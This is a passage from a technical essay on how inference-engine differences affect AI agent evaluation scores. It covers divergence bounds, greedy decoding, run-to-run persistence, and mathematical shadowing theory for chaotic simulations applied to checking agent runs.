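If the distributions are equal, runs are as similar across the two sets as within each set, and the expected result is zero. Ordinary variation between replicates therefore doesn't count as a difference. Raj and colleagues designed the test for altered prompts, but it would work equally well for comparing two engines. It detects only differences that the similarity measure captures, so a measure based on tool counts would miss any change in the order of tool calls.

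### How far a different engine can move the success rate

Comparing two engines by running the agent many times on both takes a lot of compute. A mathematical bound could make those runs unnecessary if the engines' token probabilities are close enough.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Success is an event, so two systems' success rates can't differ by more than the total variation distance between their trajectory distributions. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bound on this distance limits the change in any evaluation score. The distance for a whole run isn't simply the sum of the distances at each token.

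The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does add up in this way. For distributions P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

in units of nats when the logarithm is natural. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, set out the steps for a single response from a model. The probability of the text is the product of its token probabilities. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the divergence of the whole text is the sum of the expected divergences at each token:

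KL(run) = Σ E[KL at token t]

E is the average over the contexts that the first system's runs reach. An agent's trajectory also contains tool results. If both systems have the same environment, each result has the same probability given what came before, so that probability cancels out of the ratio. If the environments differ, the sum must also include their divergence.

Pinsker's inequality then turns the total into a limit on the total variation distance, and so on the success rate:

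change in success rate ≤ √(KL(run) / 2)

Suppose a run has 100,000 generated tokens and the engines diverge by 10⁻⁸ nats at each, which is about the divergence from moving one of two equally likely tokens from 50% to 50.007%. The total is 0.001 nats. The square root of half of that is about 0.022, so the success rate can move by at most about 2.2 percentage points.

Adding total variation distances gives a much looser bound here. A lemma in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the sum of the expected distances at each token is also a valid bound. A divergence of 10⁻⁸ allows a distance of up to about 0.00007 per token, which adds up to 7 over 100,000 tokens. No probability can change by more than 1, so a bound of 7 is uninformative. The sum grows in proportion to the length of the run, while Pinsker's bound grows only with the square root of the length.

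The sum of distances can still be the better bound when the engines differ rarely but drastically. Suppose they agree perfectly except at one position in 100 million, where one engine is almost certain to choose a token that the other has a 0.005% chance of choosing. The expected distances over 100,000 tokens add up to 0.001, which limits the change to 0.1 points. The divergence at that rare position is about 10 nats, so the expected total is 0.01 nats and Pinsker's bound is 7 points. Li and colleagues use whichever of the two kinds of bound is smaller.

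### What the measurements do to the bound

Real engines differ by far more than the 10⁻⁸ nats in the example. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a training method in which a model learns from its own responses. The engine that writes the responses and the program that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. For a 7-billion-parameter model, unmodified vLLM in BF16 diverged from the trainer by an average of 0.0008 nats per token, which is 80,000 times 10⁻⁸.

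| Generated tokens | Largest change in success rate at 10⁻⁸ nats per token | Largest change at 0.0008 nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 points | 20 points |
| 1,000 | 0.2 points | 63 points |
| 2,500 | 0.4 points | 100 points |
| 100,000 | 2.2 points | no limit |

At the measured divergence, the bound places no limit on the change in score for runs of 2,500 tokens or more. A run of 100,000 tokens has a total divergence of 80 nats, for which the formula allows a change of more than 600 points. The measurement compares an engine with a trainer, and two inference engines might diverge less. But their divergence would have to be 80,000 times smaller to bring the limit back to 2.2 points for a run that long, which in practice requires kernels that produce identical results.

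The success rate may be unchanged even when the bound is empty. With a total of 80 nats, the two trajectory distributions probably hardly overlap, and someone who had both engines' probabilities could nearly always tell which engine had written a given run. But most of the differences that identify the engine could be small preferences in wording that don't affect the outcome. The bound has to allow for the worst case, in which every detectable difference affects the outcome.

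Yu and colleagues also have evidence that the worst case is rare. They tested engines that save memory by storing numbers in 8 bits. One version, which kept the model's first and last layers in 16 bits, diverged from the trainer by at most 0.013 nats per token. At 0.013 nats, the bound would no longer rule anything out after about 150 tokens. Yet throughout training, the share of correct answers stayed close to that of the standard engine. The comparison is indirect because each engine had its own training run, so the models gradually became different.

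A large enough divergence does ruin the results. When the 8-bit format covered every layer, the divergence was more than 0.5 nats per token, and the engine's answers were almost never correct. Most of the damage came from the first layer's cache of earlier tokens. In an engine that used 8 bits only for the cache, keeping that layer's part in 16 bits reduced the estimated divergence from 0.52 to 0.0037. A different model, Llama-3.2-3B, diverged by only about 0.01 with 8 bits in every layer. Evaluators therefore can't infer the divergence from the number format and have to measure it for each model.

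Running the agent on a cheaper engine and correcting the score afterwards works in theory but is impractical for long runs. The correction weights each run by its probability on the reference engine divided by its probability on the cheaper one, and the weighted average estimates the reference system's success rate. For long texts, these ratios are so uneven that a few runs carry nearly all the weight. Yu and colleagues added four levels of noise to a model's parameters and estimate that, even at the smallest, it would take about 10²⁷ responses to get as much information as one direct sample would give. Correcting the tokens one at a time is practical, but it doesn't account for the different contexts that the two engines reach.

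Price and colleagues directly estimate the total variation distance between two engines' distributions over whole texts. They sample texts, compute each text's probability on both engines by multiplying its token probabilities, and calculate the distance from the ratios of these probabilities. Server load makes the reported probabilities noisy, so they repeat the queries and average the results. In one comparison, between two settings that used the same attention kernel, the estimated distance kept shrinking towards the noise level as repetitions were added. For two other kernels, the estimate settled above zero and more repetitions didn't reduce it, which showed that their distributions differed.

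This avoids Pinsker's inequality, but it still relies on worst-case reasoning and takes many queries for long runs. The number of queries grows with the length of the text divided by the square of the desired precision. For a precision of two points, that is roughly as many queries as it takes to score 2,500 complete runs, ignoring constant factors. An evaluator could estimate the success rate directly, just as precisely, with about that many runs.

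### Why greedy decoding breaks the argument

The bound relies on small changes in probability having small effects, which greedy decoding does not guarantee. A greedy agent in effect gives the top token a probability of 1 and every other token a probability of 0. The divergence at a step is therefore zero if two engines rank the same token first, and infinite if they rank different tokens first, because Q(x) in the formula is then zero.

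Suppose a run passes if it begins with "check" and fails if it begins with "search". One engine gives "check" a probability of 50.01% and the other gives it 49.99%. The divergence between the two distributions is less than a ten-millionth of a nat. Switching from the first engine to the second lowers the success rate by 0.02 percentage points with sampling, but from 100% to 0% with greedy decoding.

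Even a small average divergence between engines doesn't guarantee anything about a greedy score. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared training and inference engines with the same weights and found that token probabilities were close on average but differed by as much as 1.0 for a few tokens, and that the top token sometimes changed. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026), which compared text generation with and without a cache, traces such changes to near-ties between tokens, not to the size of the divergence.

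Sampling can have the same problem if the software restricts the choice to the most likely tokens, as many recommended settings do. If one engine chooses among the top 20 tokens and another among the top 30, one may produce texts that the other cannot, and the divergence can be infinite. The total variation distance stays small when the extra tokens are very unlikely, which is one reason Price and colleagues prefer it.

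*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) shows that greedy scores can differ substantially between inference engines. It compared five engines with Hugging Face's reference software, using the same weights, prompts and type of GPU, and processing one request at a time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% with the reference software and 61.9% with the engine Ollama. Each engine's score on these questions was the same in all twelve repetitions, so repeating the test on a single engine would not have revealed the gap.

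That gap of 16.6 points is the largest in the main comparison, though a further test on another type of GPU found one of 17.2. Pape and colleagues trace the differences partly to engines' default settings, which users can correct, so the gap doesn't measure rounding alone. Excluding Ollama reduces the spread for the same model and questions to 4.9 points. Scores for the larger model Qwen3-30B varied by less than 0.1 points on GSM8K across all the engines. The engine's effect can also differ from one small model to another. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026), vLLM's benchmark scores matched the reference software's exactly for two models with about one billion parameters and diverged by 0.025 for a third.

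As in Verma's test of prefix caching, individual answers often changed more than total scores did. Ollama and the reference software gave different answers to 27% of the GSM8K questions, while their accuracy differed by 16.6 points. A small difference in total score is therefore weak evidence that two engines behave alike on any particular task.

### One long run or many runs

A score can also mislead when the engine is exactly right, if the evaluator averages over the wrong thing. Imagine an agent that works through a long list of similar subtasks. At the start it settles on a method and never changes it. In 60% of runs it picks method A, which succeeds on 90% of subtasks, and in 40% it picks method B, which succeeds on 20%. Averaged over many runs, its success rate is

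0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

But no single run of 100 subtasks comes close to 62%, because the agent completes either about 90 or about 20. A longer run only gives a more precise estimate of 90% or 20%, so an evaluator who has watched one run of 10,000 subtasks may be very confident and badly wrong. Estimating the 62% requires new runs in which the agent chooses its method again. Chaos theorists call a trajectory typical if its long-run averages equal those of almost every trajectory of the system. This agent has no typical run, because almost all of its runs would need to share the same long-run average.

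Suppose a second agent chooses a method afresh for every subtask, taking A 60% of the time. Both agents average 62%, and a chart of success by position in the list would be flat at that level for each. But every long run of the second agent comes close to 62%. The difference matters to a user who needs ten subtasks in a row to succeed. The first agent, which settles on a method, achieves this in about 21% of runs, nearly all of them with method A, compared with 0.8% for the second.

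Many agents could lie between these extremes. Suppose that after each subtask, an agent using method A has a 2% chance of leaving it, and an agent using method B has a 3% chance. Over a very long run, the agent spends 60% of its time on A, so the average within the run approaches 62%. But it stays on A for about 50 subtasks at a stretch, so a run of 30 will often show only one method. Whether one long run can stand in for many depends on how long the run is relative to how long the agent keeps using one method.

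The share of runs that use each method at a given moment doesn't show how long an agent sticks to its choice. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) measured this persistence in pairs of agents playing simple games against each other. In each of ten rounds, both agents chose action A or B, and their payoffs depended on the combination. The study covered four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, four games and six descriptions of the situation, for a total of 19,200 pairs. Half of the pairs exchanged a short, non-binding message before each round.

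Their measure is the switching rate S, the share of moves from one round to the next in which an agent changes its action. If an agent chooses A with a constant probability p, then

S = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between its actions in neighbouring rounds. An agent that chooses independently each time has a ρ of zero, so it can't switch more than half the time. A higher rate means that it tends to do the opposite of what it has just done.

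Three populations can have the same average but different values of S. Suppose that in each round, half of the agents choose A. If each agent always repeats its first action, S is 0. If each agent tosses a coin every round, S averages 0.5. If every agent alternates, with half starting on A, S is 1. Even a single run of an alternating agent matches the population average, with five rounds of A and five of B, so only the order of its actions reveals the alternation.

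The agents in the study switched 63.8% of the time on average without messages and 18.9% with them. Of the 4,800 Qwen 2.5 runs without messages, 91.5% switched at every opportunity. Lorè and colleagues rule out the explanation that each agent was copying its partner's last move. Two such agents would either repeat the same action forever or take opposite actions in turn, but most of the alternating pairs switched together.

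None of the models matches the average of 63.8%. Qwen and Granite switched more than 90% of the time without messages, while Gemma and Falcon switched about a third of the time. Messages made little difference to Falcon overall, and they made the agents switch more in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and description.

All of these models are small and used no tools, and ten rounds are too few to tell a permanent cycle from a temporary one. The alternation may not reflect a strategy, since a model that avoids repeating its last output would produce the same pattern. Varying how the prompt presented the earlier rounds would have tested this, but the experiment didn't do so.

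## What shadowing proves about chaotic simulations, and what it does not

Scientists who simulate turbulent fluids know that their computed trajectories are wrong in detail, because chaos magnifies rounding errors. Many trust the averages anyway, and one common reason is shadowing, a body of mathematics about exact trajectories that stay close to inexact ones. It shows that such exact trajectories often exist, but not that their averages match those of typical trajectories.

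### An exact orbit next to an inexact one

The mathematics is simplest for a map, which is a rule f that turns each state of a system into the next. Mathematicians call the resulting sequence of states an orbit. In a true orbit, every state is exactly f of the one before. A pseudo-orbit allows an error of up to ε at each step:

|xₙ₊₁ − f(xₙ)| ≤ ε for every n

The orbit x₀, x₁, x₂, … that a computer produces by rounding at every step is a pseudo-orbit. A true orbit y₀, y₁, y₂, … shadows it within distance δ if |yₙ − xₙ| ≤ δ for every n.

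A standard example is the tent map, which acts on the numbers from 0 to 2:

φ(x) = 2x if x is below 1

φ(x) = 4 − 2x if x is 1 or more

Its graph rises in a straight line to a peak of 2 at x = 1 and then falls back to 0. Both slopes have size 2, so a small gap between two orbits doubles at each step. In the table below, a very crude computer starts at 0.30 and makes an error of 0.01 at every step.

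| Step | Computed orbit | True orbit from 0.30 | True orbit from 0.3097 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.3097 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.6194 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.20 | 1.2388 |
| 3 | 1.53 | 1.60 | 1.5225 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.9550 |
| 5 | 1.91 | 1.60 | 1.9100 |

After five steps, the computed orbit is 0.31 away from the true orbit with the same starting point. But the true orbit that starts at 0.3097 is a shadow, because it always stays within 0.01 of the computed orbit.

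In *On the probability of finding a nonphysical solution through shadowing*, Chandramoorthy and Wang (2020) find shadows like this one by working backwards. They start with the last computed value, here 1.91, and look for an earlier value that leads to it. Both 0.955 and 1.045 do, and they choose 0.955 because it is on the same side of the peak as the previous computed value, 0.95. Going backwards halves the gap between the shadow and the computed orbit instead of doubling it. If the gap at one step is d, the gap at the step before is at most (d + ε)/2, so a gap that starts at zero stays within ε however long the orbit is.

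In systems with several dimensions, errors usually grow in some directions and shrink in others. A system is uniformly hyperbolic if, at every point of the region where it settles, each small displacement splits into a shrinking part and a growing part. After t steps, the shrinking part is at most C·λᵗ times its original size, where λ is less than 1. The same bound holds for the growing part when the system runs backwards. "Uniformly" means that the same C and λ work at every point, so the stretching doesn't fade out anywhere. A mathematician can then determine the shadow by fixing its position in the shrinking directions at the start of the orbit and in the growing directions at the end.

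The shadowing lemma, which Dmitri Anosov and Rufus Bowen proved under slightly different conditions, covers these systems. For every distance δ there is an error size ε such that any pseudo-orbit that stays near the region where the system is hyperbolic, with errors of at most ε, has a true orbit within δ of it. Since ε does not depend on the length of the orbit, the true orbit can stay that close forever.

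### How long the shadows last

The lemma does not directly apply to most systems that scientists simulate, because few of them are uniformly hyperbolic. Hammel, Yorke and Grebogi (1987), in *Do numerical orbits of chaotic dynamical processes represent true orbits?*, tested by computation whether shadows exist anyway. If errors double at each step and the computer keeps 50 binary digits, then after about 50 steps the computed orbit bears no relation to the true orbit from the same starting point. But for the map f(x) = 3.8x(1 − x), starting at x = 0.4, they found a true orbit that stayed within 10⁻⁸ of the computed one for ten million steps. This map is not uniformly hyperbolic, because its graph is flat at x = ½. They obtained similar results for the two-dimensional Hénon map.

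They also conjectured that, with errors of size ε, a shadow usually stays within √ε for about 1/√ε steps. With errors of 10⁻¹⁴, for example, it would stay within 10⁻⁷ for about ten million steps. The square root probably comes from the flat top of the graph, where the height falls with the square of the distance from ½. An error of ε in the height there corresponds to a shift of roughly √ε in x, and an orbit comes within √ε of ½ about once every 1/√ε steps.

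In *Shadowing of physical trajectories in chaotic dynamics*, Grebogi, Hammel and colleagues (1990) turned this kind of computation into a proof for particular orbits. Refinement first adjusts the computed orbit to reduce its errors. Containment then places a small box around each point and checks that the map stretches every box right across the next one. If it does, some true orbit must pass through all the boxes. The method needs clear stretching and shrinking along that particular orbit, but not uniform hyperbolicity.

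Shadowing can depend on tiny details of a system. Coven, Kan and Yorke (1988), in *Pseudo-Orbit Shadowing in the Family of Tent Maps*, studied tent maps with slopes between √2 and 2. Almost all of them have the shadowing property, but every interval of slopes, however short, contains some that don't. A lower slope also lowers the map's peak, so an error can push the computed orbit above the peak, to a value the map cannot produce. They also prove that a tent map with a slightly larger slope always has a true orbit near the computed one, though that map is a different system from the one being simulated.

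A more serious obstacle arises when the same direction sometimes shrinks errors and sometimes magnifies them. Suppose gaps in one direction halve at each step for a while and then start to double. A true orbit can stay close during the doubling only if it is in exactly the right position when the doubling begins. We can adjust that position only by changing where the orbit starts, and the halving shrinks any such change. After 30 steps of halving, a correction of 10⁻¹⁶ requires moving the start by about 10⁻⁷. After 50 steps, it requires moving the start by about 0.1, which is too far for the orbit to be a useful shadow.

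A finite-time Lyapunov exponent is the average growth rate over a limited stretch of an orbit. In this example it is first negative and then positive. According to *Shadowing high-dimensional Hamiltonian systems*, Dawson, Sauer and their co-workers derived laws between 1994 and 2002 that predict how long shadows last from how far these exponents stay from zero. The worst case is a system in which the number of expanding directions changes along the orbit. *Statistics of shadowing time in nonhyperbolic chaotic systems with unstable dimension variability* concludes that no true orbit in such a system stays near a computed one for a reasonable length of time.

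These fluctuations are probably common in systems with many dimensions, and the conjecture of Hammel and colleagues doesn't seem to carry over to them. Tikhomirov (2014), in *Shadowing in linear skew products*, studied a system in which one part behaves like an endless series of coin tosses and determines how much another part stretches or shrinks. He reduced the question of how good the shadow is to a classic problem, the chance that a random series of wins and losses ruins a gambler, where a long run of bad luck corresponds to a long stretch of shrinking. His estimate contradicts the higher-dimensional version of the conjecture.

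A missing shadow doesn't prove that a simulation's averages are wrong. The talk abstract *Shadowing breakdown and large simulation errors* treats the accuracy of those averages as an open question and proposes a law for how their bias grows with the error at each step.

### Why the shadow has to be typical

Where a shadow does exist, it is a true orbit that stays close to the computed one, so the two have nearly the same averages. If the shadow is never more than δ away, their average positions differ by at most δ. The simulated averages are close to the system's only if the shadow is a typical orbit, meaning one with the usual long-run averages.

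The physical measure is a probability distribution that gives each region the share of time a typical orbit spends there. An orbit from a randomly chosen start follows this distribution with probability 1. For the tent map, the physical measure is uniform on the interval from 0 to 2. But some true orbits have averages that differ from those of typical orbits. For example, an orbit that starts at 4/3 stays there forever, and one that starts at 4/5 alternates between 4/5 and 8/5.

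Atypical orbits can give nearly the right value for one average and a completely wrong value for another. Chandramoorthy and Wang computed three repeating orbits of the Lorenz equations, a three-variable chaotic model of atmospheric convection. The third variable, u₃, averaged between 23.05 and 23.37 on these orbits, compared with 23.67 on a typical one. The average of exp(−u₃²/2), which depends on rare low values of u₃, was at most 3 × 10⁻²² on the repeating orbits and about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ on a typical one.

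A shadow's starting point depends on the errors in the computation, so the shadow may be an atypical orbit, which a random start would have no chance of hitting. In the worked example, 0.3097 came from calculating backwards from the last value, and every error along the way affected it. Lanford (1998), in *Informal Remarks on the Orbit Structure of Discrete Approximations to Chaotic Maps*, identified this as the flaw in the usual argument, since the theorem guarantees a true orbit near the computed one, but not a typical one.

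Lanford's simplest counterexample is the map that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Computers store numbers in binary, where doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so the computation involves no rounding. The computed orbit is an exact orbit of the map, which makes it its own shadow. But a computer stores only a limited number of digits, and once they have all moved past the binary point, usually after about 50 steps, the orbit stays at zero forever, whereas a typical orbit of the map visits the whole interval evenly.

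Other maps give much better results. Lanford tested the map 2x + 0.5x(1 − x), again dropping the whole-number part. Its slope is at least 1.5 everywhere. A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so every computed orbit eventually repeats. From 1,000 random starts in double precision, Lanford found seven repeating cycles. The cycle that attracted the most starts was about 27.6 million steps long, and a histogram of its values was almost indistinguishable from the true distribution.

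He then tried the map 1 − 2x² on the interval from −1 to 1. Its typical orbits also have well-defined averages, but this time 890 of the 1,000 computed orbits ended at −1 and stayed there. A change of coordinates turns this map into the tent map, so true orbits shadow these computed orbits too. But the only true orbits that stay close to −1 forever are those that land on it exactly, and they are atypical.

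Lanford deliberately ran these orbits for longer than the computer's precision justifies. With N representable numbers, a computed orbit usually begins to repeat after about √N steps, or about 100 million in double precision. He suggested that a theory of reliable averages should cover orbits much longer than the logarithm of N but much shorter than √N. Such orbits have long since diverged from the true orbit with the same starting point, but they haven't begun to repeat. He knew of no proof that their averages are right.

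### Right averages with an atypical shadow

The errors in Lanford's experiments come from rounding and are hard to analyse. Chandramoorthy and Wang instead change the map itself by a known amount and treat an orbit of the changed map as a pseudo-orbit of the original. One of their examples is the tilted tent map, whose peak is at 1 + s instead of 1:

φₛ(x) = 2x/(1 + s) if x is below 1 + s

φₛ(x) = 2(2 − x)/(1 − s) if x is 1 + s or more

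At s = 0.1, the peak moves to 1.1, and the two slopes become about 1.82 and −2.22. A typical orbit of this map still visits the interval from 0 to 2 uniformly, because the map keeps evenly spread points evenly spread. After one step, the points in a small interval of width w come from two intervals, one of width 0.55w to the left of the peak and one of width 0.45w to the right. Together these have width w, so the density stays the same.

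The shadow is an orbit of the original tent map, and it is left of that map's peak whenever the tilted orbit is left of the tilted map's peak. The tilted orbit spends 55% of its time left of its peak, because 0 to 1.1 is 55% of the interval. The shadow therefore spends 55% of its time between 0 and 1, compared with 50% for a typical orbit of the tent map. Its average position is about 0.947, compared with 1 for a typical orbit, even though it is never more than 0.2 away from the tilted orbit.

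In this example, the inexact orbit has the right averages, but the exact orbit that shadows it does not. A simulation can therefore have correct statistics without a typical shadow, so an atypical shadow is no evidence that its statistics are wrong.

Chandramoorthy and Wang emphasise that the shadow is atypical with probability 1. This is true for every s between 0 and 1, but the difference from typical behaviour can be small. At s = 0.01, the shadow spends 50.5% of its time in the lower half and stays within 0.02 of the tilted orbit. The shadow's distribution is always a fractal, with dense and sparse intervals at every scale, but for small s most practical measurements would hardly distinguish it from a uniform distribution.

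Changes other than tilting can also produce atypical shadows. When Chandramoorthy and Wang lowered the peak of the tent map or bent its sides in two different ways, the shadows again had fractal distributions. Only stretching the whole map evenly gave typical shadows. Chandramoorthy and Wang found similarly rough distributions in a one-dimensional approximation of the Lorenz equations, though the changes there were fairly large, such as raising one parameter from 10 to 15.

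### A tiny change with a large effect

Chandramoorthy and Wang's last example, the plucked tent map, has different averages from the original tent map. They replace each straight side of the tent with a fine zigzag. The parameter s sets how much the slopes differ from those of the original, and n sets how many teeth the zigzag has. The slopes have sizes 2/(1 + s) and 2/(1 − s), and the two maps differ by at most s/2ⁿ⁺¹ at any point. At s = 0.1 and n = 6, this is less than 0.0008, and the two graphs look identical on a page.

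For n = 0, one can work out the averages from the probabilities of moving between the four quarters of the interval. A typical orbit spends the following shares of its time in them:

| Part of the interval | Original tent map | Plucked map, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 25% | 20.25% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 25% | 24.75% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 25% | 30.25% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 25% | 24.75% |

These shares are the same for every n, even though each increase in n halves the size of the change. The binary digits of x explain why. Each step of the tent map moves the digits one place to the left, so a digit far behind the binary point eventually reaches the front, where it helps determine which part of the interval the orbit is in. In a typical orbit of the original map, a digit differs from the one before it half the time. The zigzag raises this to 55% for new digits. A larger n applies the bias to a digit further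 back, so the bias takes longer to reach the front but is just as strong.

Chandramoorthy and Wang draw broad conclusions from such examples, including that "we can control the climate through subtle perturbations". This seems to conflict with linear response, a theory that David Ruelle helped to develop. In a uniformly hyperbolic system, a small, smooth change in a parameter s changes each average smoothly:

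average at s = average at 0 + c·s + smaller terms

The coefficient c depends on the system, the quantity and the kind of change. The tent map has a corner at its peak, so the theory for smooth systems doesn't strictly cover it, but its averages follow the same pattern. The share of time in the first quarter is (1 − s)²/4, or 1/4 − s/2 plus a term in s². Reducing s to 0.001 brings the share back to 24.95%.

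The example looks dramatic because the change is measured by height alone. Let h be the largest amount by which the zigzag moves a value. The share then falls by about 2ⁿ·h, so the coefficient is 64 at n = 6 and doubles each time n increases by one. The slopes differ from 2 by about a tenth throughout, however small h becomes. The example therefore shows that nearly equal outputs do not guarantee nearly equal averages, but it does not refute linear response, which also requires the derivatives to be close. Even when they are close, the coefficient can be large.

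Chandramoorthy and Wang acknowledge that uniformly hyperbolic systems have linear response, but argue that uniform hyperbolicity is an idealisation that real systems are more likely to violate. They also note that some physical systems behave as if they satisfied it. Maps of a single variable can't settle whether the climate is one of them. Controlling the climate would also take a change that pushes in a consistent direction at every step, as the teeth of the zigzag do.

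The example is more worrying for computer arithmetic, because rounding turns a smooth graph into a staircase with minute steps, which is also a change that is tiny in height but not in slope. How much rounding distorts an average depends on whether the errors mostly go in one direction. In the doubling map, the computer fills every empty place with a zero, whereas in a random number half of those digits would be ones. The value therefore collapses to zero, and the averages are completely wrong. Higher precision would only delay the collapse. In Lanford's first map, the errors seem to cancel.

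### Learned models of the Lorenz equations

Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, tested whether matching derivatives improves averages in practice. They trained neural networks to imitate the Lorenz equations, using 10,000 points from a simulated orbit. Given the current state, a network had to predict the state 0.01 time units later. In the standard training method, the network minimises the squared error of this prediction. Writing F for the true map and G for the network's, a second method minimises

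‖G(x) − F(x)‖² + λ·‖dG(x) − dF(x)‖²

where dG and dF are the matrices of derivatives, and λ now sets how much weight they get. The second method therefore also teaches the network how a small change in the current state affects the next one.

A simple network trained by the standard method had an average relative error of less than 5% on 8,000 test points. But when Park and colleagues ran it for 50,000 steps, its orbit did not follow the Lorenz distribution. They measured the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other. They did the same for two other types of network:

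| Network | Distance, standard training | Distance, derivatives also matched |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network (MLP) | 18.97 | 0.68 |
| ResNet | 1.36 | 0.14 |
| Fourier neural operator | 10.54 | 1.31 |

A distance of 18.97 is very large for a system whose third variable averages about 24. Matching the derivatives reduced the distance by a factor of 8 to 28. The type of network also mattered, since the ResNet with standard training was almost as accurate as the Fourier neural operator with derivative matching. A model can therefore have fairly good averages without being trained on derivatives.

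Park and colleagues also prove a theorem that gives conditions for accurate averages. The true system must be uniformly hyperbolic. The model must have small errors in both its values and its derivatives at every step along its own orbits, for almost all starts. The true orbits that shadow the model's orbits must also have averages close to those of the physical measure. The proof adds two distances:

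distance from model to truth ≤ distance from model to shadow + distance from shadow to truth

The shadowing lemma keeps the first distance small when the errors in values and derivatives are small. The second distance is small by assumption. The theorem requires only a shadow whose averages are nearly right, not an exactly typical one, so the tilted tent map satisfies this condition when s is small.

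The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the shadow's averages are right. A model that stays close to its shadow has nearly the same averages, so this comes close to assuming that the model's averages are right. Park and colleagues list the assumption as a limitation. They can't say in general which systems satisfy it, and the link between atypical shadows and averages that are very sensitive to small changes is not fully understood.

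The theorem doesn't cover Park and colleagues' main experiment either, because the Lorenz equations are not uniformly hyperbolic. The improvement there is an empirical result, which they also found in most of the other systems they tested, including one with 127 dimensions. An exception was the plucked tent map, where networks trained with derivative matching learned both the map's values and its derivatives well but still got the long-run averages wrong. Derivative matching can also take a lot of computation in systems with many variables, because the derivatives have to be estimated.

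Park and colleagues also trained a different kind of model, which adds random noise at each step and learns to generate orbits with the right distribution. It reproduced the Lorenz distribution well, even though the Lorenz equations contain no noise and the model's rule for moving from one state to the next was inaccurate. It needed about a million training samples, a hundred times as many as the networks with derivative matching needed.

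## Shadowing-style checks on agent runs

Evaluators have several ways to investigate whether an agent's trajectory is typical of the true system. The question comes from shadowing theory, though that theory's theorems do not apply to agent runs.

### What does not carry over

A shadow has to stay within a small distance of the computed trajectory, but two different texts are always at least one token apart. A run that differs from the tested run by one token may end differently, for example if the token is part of a file path.

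The proofs also rely on moving the starting point slightly. In the tent map, the computed orbit began at 0.30 and its shadow at 0.3097. An agent run begins with a fixed prompt, which can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount.

The tent map's next state depends only on the current number, and a typical orbit has long-run averages because it keeps returning to every part of the interval. An agent's next token depends on everything in its context. In a scaffold such as nano-agent, the context grows at every step, so a run never returns to an earlier state. (Jaca and colleagues avoid this difficulty by modelling a fixed-length window that drops its oldest entry.) Runs also end, often after a few dozen tool calls, so a single run has no long-run average. For an agent, "typical" therefore has to describe how a run compares with other runs of the same task.

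Nobody seems to have shown that agents are hyperbolic, either. *Uniform Hyperbolicity and Symbolic Dynamics* (2026) gives an explicit limit on the distance between a pseudo-orbit and its shadow, but this limit depends on how strongly the system stretches and shrinks small changes. The closest measurements for language models come from Jaca and colleagues, who calculated how each part of a small reasoning model affects a tiny change. The attention and feed-forward blocks could magnify a change at every layer, while the normalisation steps, which rescale the numbers, counteracted this. Over a whole forward pass, a change grew in the early layers, stayed about the same size in the middle and shrank towards the end.

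Hyperbolicity requires the rates at which small differences grow and shrink to stay within the same limits everywhere and from each generated token to the next, so a mixture of growth and shrinkage is far from enough. Choosing a token interrupts any such pattern, because a slight change in the probabilities either leaves the text unchanged or replaces a whole token.

*Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that language models are sensitive to initial conditions, based on an experiment that suppressed weakly active neurons. Suppressing neurons arguably changes the model rather than its initial conditions. Even if language models are sensitive in this way, they aren't necessarily hyperbolic.

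No published study appears to have tested agent runs for shadows. The checks below are therefore based on reasoning from standard results in probability and statistics, except where a named study has tried something similar.

### Why finding a shadow proves nothing

If an agent samples from its full vocabulary, every run has an exact shadow. The formula that turns a language model's output into probabilities gives each token a probability above zero, so the reference model could produce any sequence of tokens, even random characters, provided that the tools could return the same results. The distance between a run from an altered engine and its shadow is therefore zero, however bad the engine is.

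Greedy decoding allows only one run if the engine and the tools are deterministic, so a run from an altered engine either matches that run exactly or is one the original engine could not have produced. If the software samples only from the most likely tokens, many runs are possible, but the original engine could not have produced a run that contains even one excluded token.

For a sampling agent, a useful check tests whether the reference model would ordinarily produce runs like the ones it is being compared with. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 choices, and at each one the reference model picks between two options with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The most probable single run takes the likelier option every time, but almost no sampled run looks like that. About 95% of sampled runs take the likelier option between 569 and 631 times.

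An evaluator can distinguish sampled runs from the most probable run by their surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of a run's probability. Sampled runs average about 0.67 nats per choice, and nearly all fall within 0.02 of that, while the most probable run has only 0.51. Greedy output also has unusually low surprisal for a sampling agent.

A run with a normal total surprisal can still be atypical in ways that matter. Suppose the agent deletes a folder, which the reference model would do one time in a thousand. This adds 6.9 nats to a total of about 670, which already has a standard deviation of 6.3 between runs. Ordinary variation in wording can hide the deletion, so the evaluator has to examine many runs and their outcomes.

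### Reweighting runs from an altered engine

Suppose a developer has 1,000 runs from a cheap engine and wants to know the success rate on the reference engine. The developer needs the exact tokens and outcome of each run, the probabilities that the cheap engine gave to the generated tokens, and a way to obtain the reference engine's probabilities for the same tokens. The calculation has four steps:

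1. Feed each finished run to the reference engine and record the probability of every generated token in its context. Tool results belong to the context but don't get a score.
2. For each generated token, subtract the logarithm of the cheap engine's probability from the logarithm of the reference engine's, and add up the differences over the run.
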